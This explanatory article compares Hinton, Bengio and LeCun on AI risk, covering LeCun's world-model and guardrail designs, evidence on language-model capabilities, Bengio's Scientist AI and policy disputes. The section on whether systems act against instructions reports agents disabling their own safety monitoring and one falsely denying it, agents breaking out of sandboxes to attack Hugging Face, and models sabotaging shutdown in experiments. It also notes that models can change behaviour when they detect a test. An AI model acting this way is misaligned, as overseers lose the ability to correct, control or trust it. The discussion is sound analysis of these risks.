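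LeCun has supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. In a 2024 post, he assumed that each of the two million fibers in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, which gives about 1,150 trillion bytes. At the time, a large language model was trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, so the child had taken in more than 50 times as much. LeCun later used a rate of one byte a second and a larger body of text, which put both totals at roughly 100 trillion bytes.

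Even in the later version, a child collects as much data in four years as a model gets from most of the public internet, which suggests that text is a small part of what there is to learn from. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because much of what a child sees is repetitive, while text condenses what many people have learned. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can only learn structure from data that has structure.

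Another of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that an answer is still correct is about 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models now learn to reason at length before they answer and can correct mistakes while reasoning, so LeCun's argument is much weaker than when he began making it in 2023.

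LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He says the people who most want power are seldom the most intelligent. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate because their ancestors evolved in social groups, where status helped them survive and reproduce. AI did not evolve that way, so they said it would have no such wish unless somebody built it in. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another.

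These examples show that intelligence and the desire for power don't always occur together. But they don't rebut the argument of Hinton and Bengio, who expect a system to seek control because control is useful, whatever its instincts. LeCun replies that engineers choose a system's objectives and can include some that rule out harmful ways of reaching the others.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), he described how such a system might work. The design has six modules, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarizes. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, giving bad ones a high cost. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory tracks states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules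 for the task.

To plan, the actor first proposes a series of actions. The world model predicts the state that would follow each one, and the cost module adds up the costs:

total cost = sum over predicted states of (intrinsic cost + critic's estimate of future cost)

The actor then changes the actions to lower the total. It can do this efficiently because every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would affect the total. The system carries out the first action or two, checks the result and plans again. With practice, it can learn to do familiar tasks without planning, as an experienced driver does.

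Learning cannot change the intrinsic cost, which VentureBeat compares to hunger, pain and fear in animals. The critic learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs. In later talks LeCun called this approach "objective-driven AI" and described some of the fixed objectives as guardrails. A household robot might have a guardrail against waving its arms while it holds a knife near people. The robot would choose its actions by minimizing cost, so it would reject any plan it predicted would break that rule. LeCun considers this safer than training a language model to refuse harmful requests, since an unusual prompt can get around that training.

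The world model would leave out details that nobody can predict and that rarely matter, such as how each leaf moves in a video of a street. LeCun's method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the present and the future into simplified representations and predicts one from the other. It is trained to give a low "energy" to pairs that fit together and a high energy to pairs that do not, an idea the three men had explained in 2021. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the design, also covers a hierarchical version, which would let a system plan in broad outline and then fill in the details.

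However, the guardrails depend on the learned parts of the system. A fixed rule against hurting people works only if the perception module recognizes people and the world model correctly predicts what will hurt them. Engineers would also have to turn "harm" into a cost that the system cannot lower in unintended ways. LeCun's design has the advantage of making the objectives explicit, but choosing them is still a problem.

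In August 2025 LeCun called Hinton's idea of a motherly AI a simplified version of what he himself had proposed for years, and named empathy and submission to humans as two guardrails he would build in. But he remains far less worried than Hinton. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the rogue agents of 2026. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face did exactly what people had asked of them, in badly designed test environments, and that better design and oversight would have prevented the attack. He also thinks AI executives do great damage when they tell the public that AI could kill everyone.

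LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models. The company raised US$1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In May 2026, researchers close to LeCun published mathematical support for JEPA's training target, but their work also showed that current models are still brittle. LeCun now has a commercial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end, though he was making it well before he founded the company.

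### Kording and Lillicrap

The program's current directors do not appear to have taken a public position on whether AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. Lillicrap works at Google DeepMind, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems, but his job does not show what he thinks about the danger.

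## Where the three part, and what the evidence shows

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether AI built on language models can surpass people, whether capable systems act against instructions, whether engineers can design safety in, and what governments and companies should do. Results from 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against some of LeCun's claims about language models. There is much less evidence about the safety designs, which are still mostly proposals.

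### Can systems built on language models surpass people?

Hinton and Bengio think today's methods could soon produce AI more capable than people. LeCun expects language models to fall short of that because they learn too little about the physical world from text.

The evidence against LeCun's view is strongest in mathematics. According to Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on October 26, 2026, that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time a computer needs to solve the hardest cases of certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. A system that could only repeat what people had written would not have found the disproof.

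LeCun now says that current AI replays knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software. He made the remark at a forum in Seoul on October 12, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) wrote in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This exception is large because AI research is mostly mathematics and software. Systems that excel at both could help build better systems, including the physical world models that LeCun thinks are missing.

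OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, tries to measure how often agents succeed at the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

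These figures come from real work, so they are more informative than most benchmark scores. But staff choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

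METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether such help speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, the study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

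Agents are weaker at judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills that matter for AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good. OpenAI's researchers also criticized their agents' judgment, although they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the company's newest flagship model.

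LeCun's alternative has produced more modest results. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the goal, the system planned by predicting the results of possible movements. Robot arms in two new laboratories picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This was impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were simple, the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, and the results depended on the camera's position.

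The evidence refutes the claim that language models can only recombine what people already know. It also refutes LeCun's argument that small errors must accumulate and ruin any long answer, since agents now complete tasks that would take a person hours. It does not settle his claim that AI needs to learn from video and action to understand the physical world as well as people do. LeCun could reply that the recent successes do not come from pure language models, because developers added reinforcement learning and software tools. Some of his older predictions would then still stand, but they would have little bearing on the systems companies build.

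The part of his claim that still holds is also not very reassuring, because an AI system does not need to be able to load a dishwasher to attack a computer network or help design its successor.

A test with robots could settle the physical question. Researchers would put robots in unfamiliar homes, some running on descendants of language models and others on world models like LeCun's, and give each as much practice at a new chore as a person needs. If the robots running on descendants of language models learned as quickly as people, LeCun's claim would be mostly refuted. On research ability, the most informative result would be a blind comparison in which AI agents chose better research directions than senior scientists, judged by what the projects found.

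### Do capable systems act against instructions?

Hinton and Bengio expect capable agents to seek control because control helps with almost any goal. LeCun thinks the rogue agents of 2026 only followed instructions. He told Forlini that their sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies run agents, were "leaky and horribly designed".

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. It published six of them in September, the first under a new disclosure policy. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that one involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient". Four more, disclosed in October, involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of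 these as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

LeCun's explanation fits part of this record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to exploit a software flaw, and their sandbox failed to contain them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for that attack.

But the explanation fits badly with two cases that OpenAI described on October 20. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. One then falsely denied having done so, though nobody had asked it to. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task beyond the limits people intended, but also said it had no satisfying explanation.

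Bengio's theory could account for over-persistence. He argues that an agent keeps pursuing whatever earned it rewards in training, so it might well disable a monitor that kept it from finishing a task.

The two accounts make different predictions. If agents are merely over-persistent, they should stop misbehaving when the task is done or when clear instructions rule out the shortcut. If training has given them a broader tendency to seek control, they should sometimes seek it even when it does not help with the task.

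Experiments on older models support over-persistence as the explanation for shutdown resistance. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, then told models explicitly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared in their version of the experiment.

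This is reassuring only if people can foresee every conflict and write an instruction for it. An agent that disables its monitoring to finish a task is hard to control whatever its reason. Hinton's near-term fear does not depend on hidden goals either. *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hinton warned in November of a large accident within a year, such as a temporary failure of financial systems or power grids.

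The 19 cases are also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, so even very rare failures would produce some incidents. But OpenAI took months to find two critical cases and may have missed others.

A good test of the two accounts would be to repeat the shutdown experiments on the strongest current models, with the task already finished and the limits spelled out. If agents still tried to stay running or gain access, that would be strong evidence for Hinton and Bengio's account. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated and change their behavior, so the experimenters would have to disguise the test.

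### Can engineers design safety in?

Bengio wants to build a predictor without goals, LeCun wants an agent with fixed guardrails, and Hinton wants a system that cares about people, though he has no method for building one. Bengio's predictor, called Scientist AI, has the most detailed theory. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue formally that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

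The argument assumes that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. It also assumes that software has relabeled the training data, so that "this drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer said that this drug is safe". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs are labeled as facts.

To cause serious harm, the argument goes, a predictor would have to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Few of the possible predictors would do this by chance, and nothing in the training would push toward it. The paper groups predictors by how far their answers are from the right probabilities and proves that:

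P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is sound, but the paper relies on informal arguments that R is tiny and C is small. If training favored dangerous predictors for some unexpected reason, C could be large enough to make the bound useless. This would be hard to check by experiment, because dangerous predictors should be too rare to find by sampling.

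The paper describes other gaps. It lists what the relabeling software must do but does not supply a finished algorithm. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompts written to trick the system, or agents that people build on top of it. A network might also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system state its reasons in plain language and check that the probabilities of those reasons are consistent, but they accept that this solves only part of the problem. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and adds independent checks on the whole system.

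An experiment has partly tested LeCun's design. The V-JEPA 2 robots planned much as he had proposed, by choosing the movements that they predicted would bring them closest to the goal. But the planner minimized distance from the goal, with no separate penalty for harming people, so the experiment did not test his guardrails. In Seoul, LeCun also said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. This is in tension with his older argument that unusual prompts can get around such training.

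Both designs can block only the harm they predict. Bengio's paper concedes that its theorems do not show whether the training data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. LeCun's robot would have the same problem with an object or situation its world model had never learned about.

Anthropic has tested how well ordinary alignment training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehavior to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised test scores but did not improve behavior in separate audits.

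These results give some hope that a model can learn principles that hold beyond its training examples. However, Lindsey wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This supports Bengio's view that current training is an unreliable basis for safety, but it does not show that his alternative would work better.

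A direct comparison would help answer that. Outside testers could plant harmful actions in an agent's work and see whether a Scientist AI guardrail caught more of them than an ordinary language model of the same size. They could also count how many harmless actions each one blocked by mistake. For LeCun's design, testers could put a robot in unfamiliar surroundings and count how often it broke a guardrail because it had failed to predict the result of a movement.

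### What should governments and companies do?

Since May 2023, Hinton and Bengio have taken the same side in nearly every public dispute over AI risk, with LeCun on the other.

| Date | Statement or event | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Letter calling for a six-month pause | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
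| June 2023 | Munk Debate on existential threat | Did not take part | Argued for | Argued against |
| May 2024 | *Science* paper on extreme risks | Co-author | Lead author | Not an author |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Supported | Supported | Opposed |
| October 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

In its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton thought a halt in the United States would not stop work in China. LeCun rejected the letter's premise. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun replied that it was too early to discuss making superhuman AI safe when nobody could yet design an AI as intelligent as a dog.

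At the Munk Debate in Toronto, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark fell from 67% to 64% during the debate. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organizers judge a debate by the change in the vote.

The 2024 paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, made more specific proposals. It recommended that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and that governments license the most capable systems and be ready to halt development if dangerous abilities appeared. Pieter Abbeel, an adviser to the CIFAR program in 2017–2018, was one of its 25 authors.

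California's SB 1047 would have turned some of these ideas into law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. LeCun argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than research, and that fear of liability would stop companies from releasing open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A narrower state law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

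The three disagree more deeply about open weights than about any one bill. LeCun thinks that wide access spreads power and lets more people find and fix flaws. Hinton has compared releasing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Bengio values openness in general, but would not release models capable of serious harm, since nobody can take the weights back. The most useful evidence would show whether attackers with open models can do serious damage that they could not do with closed models and public information.

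By 2026 their positions on the speed of AI development had hardened. Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. Bengio now wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Hinton told Kennedy he was pleased Anthropic was warning about its own technology. In Seoul, LeCun opposed a slowdown, arguing that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity could not suddenly appear.

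OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 offers a little evidence on slowing down. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. In August it placed extra restrictions on one model, Astra. OpenAI found that over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work it analyzed, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Companies can evidently pause and restart under stricter controls. But limits on a single model mostly move the work elsewhere, which is a reason to prefer rules that cover every leading developer. A longer pause would be easier to justify if companies could show that the shorter one had uncovered serious problems they would otherwise have missed.

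Each side has accused the other of bias. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put much of its money into AI risk. The charge is somewhat relevant to Bengio, because LawZero's early donors included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. But Bengio signed the pause letter more than two years before LawZero existed, so the donors more likely chose him for his views than changed them. Most of LawZero's money now comes from the Canadian and German governments.

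Critics of LeCun noted that he defended open weights while Meta, his employer, was releasing its models that way. But he had dismissed fears of AI domination in 2019, well before Meta's first large open-weight language models, and he kept that view after leaving the company. Hinton is the hardest of the three to accuse of self-interest, since he quit Google before he began campaigning.
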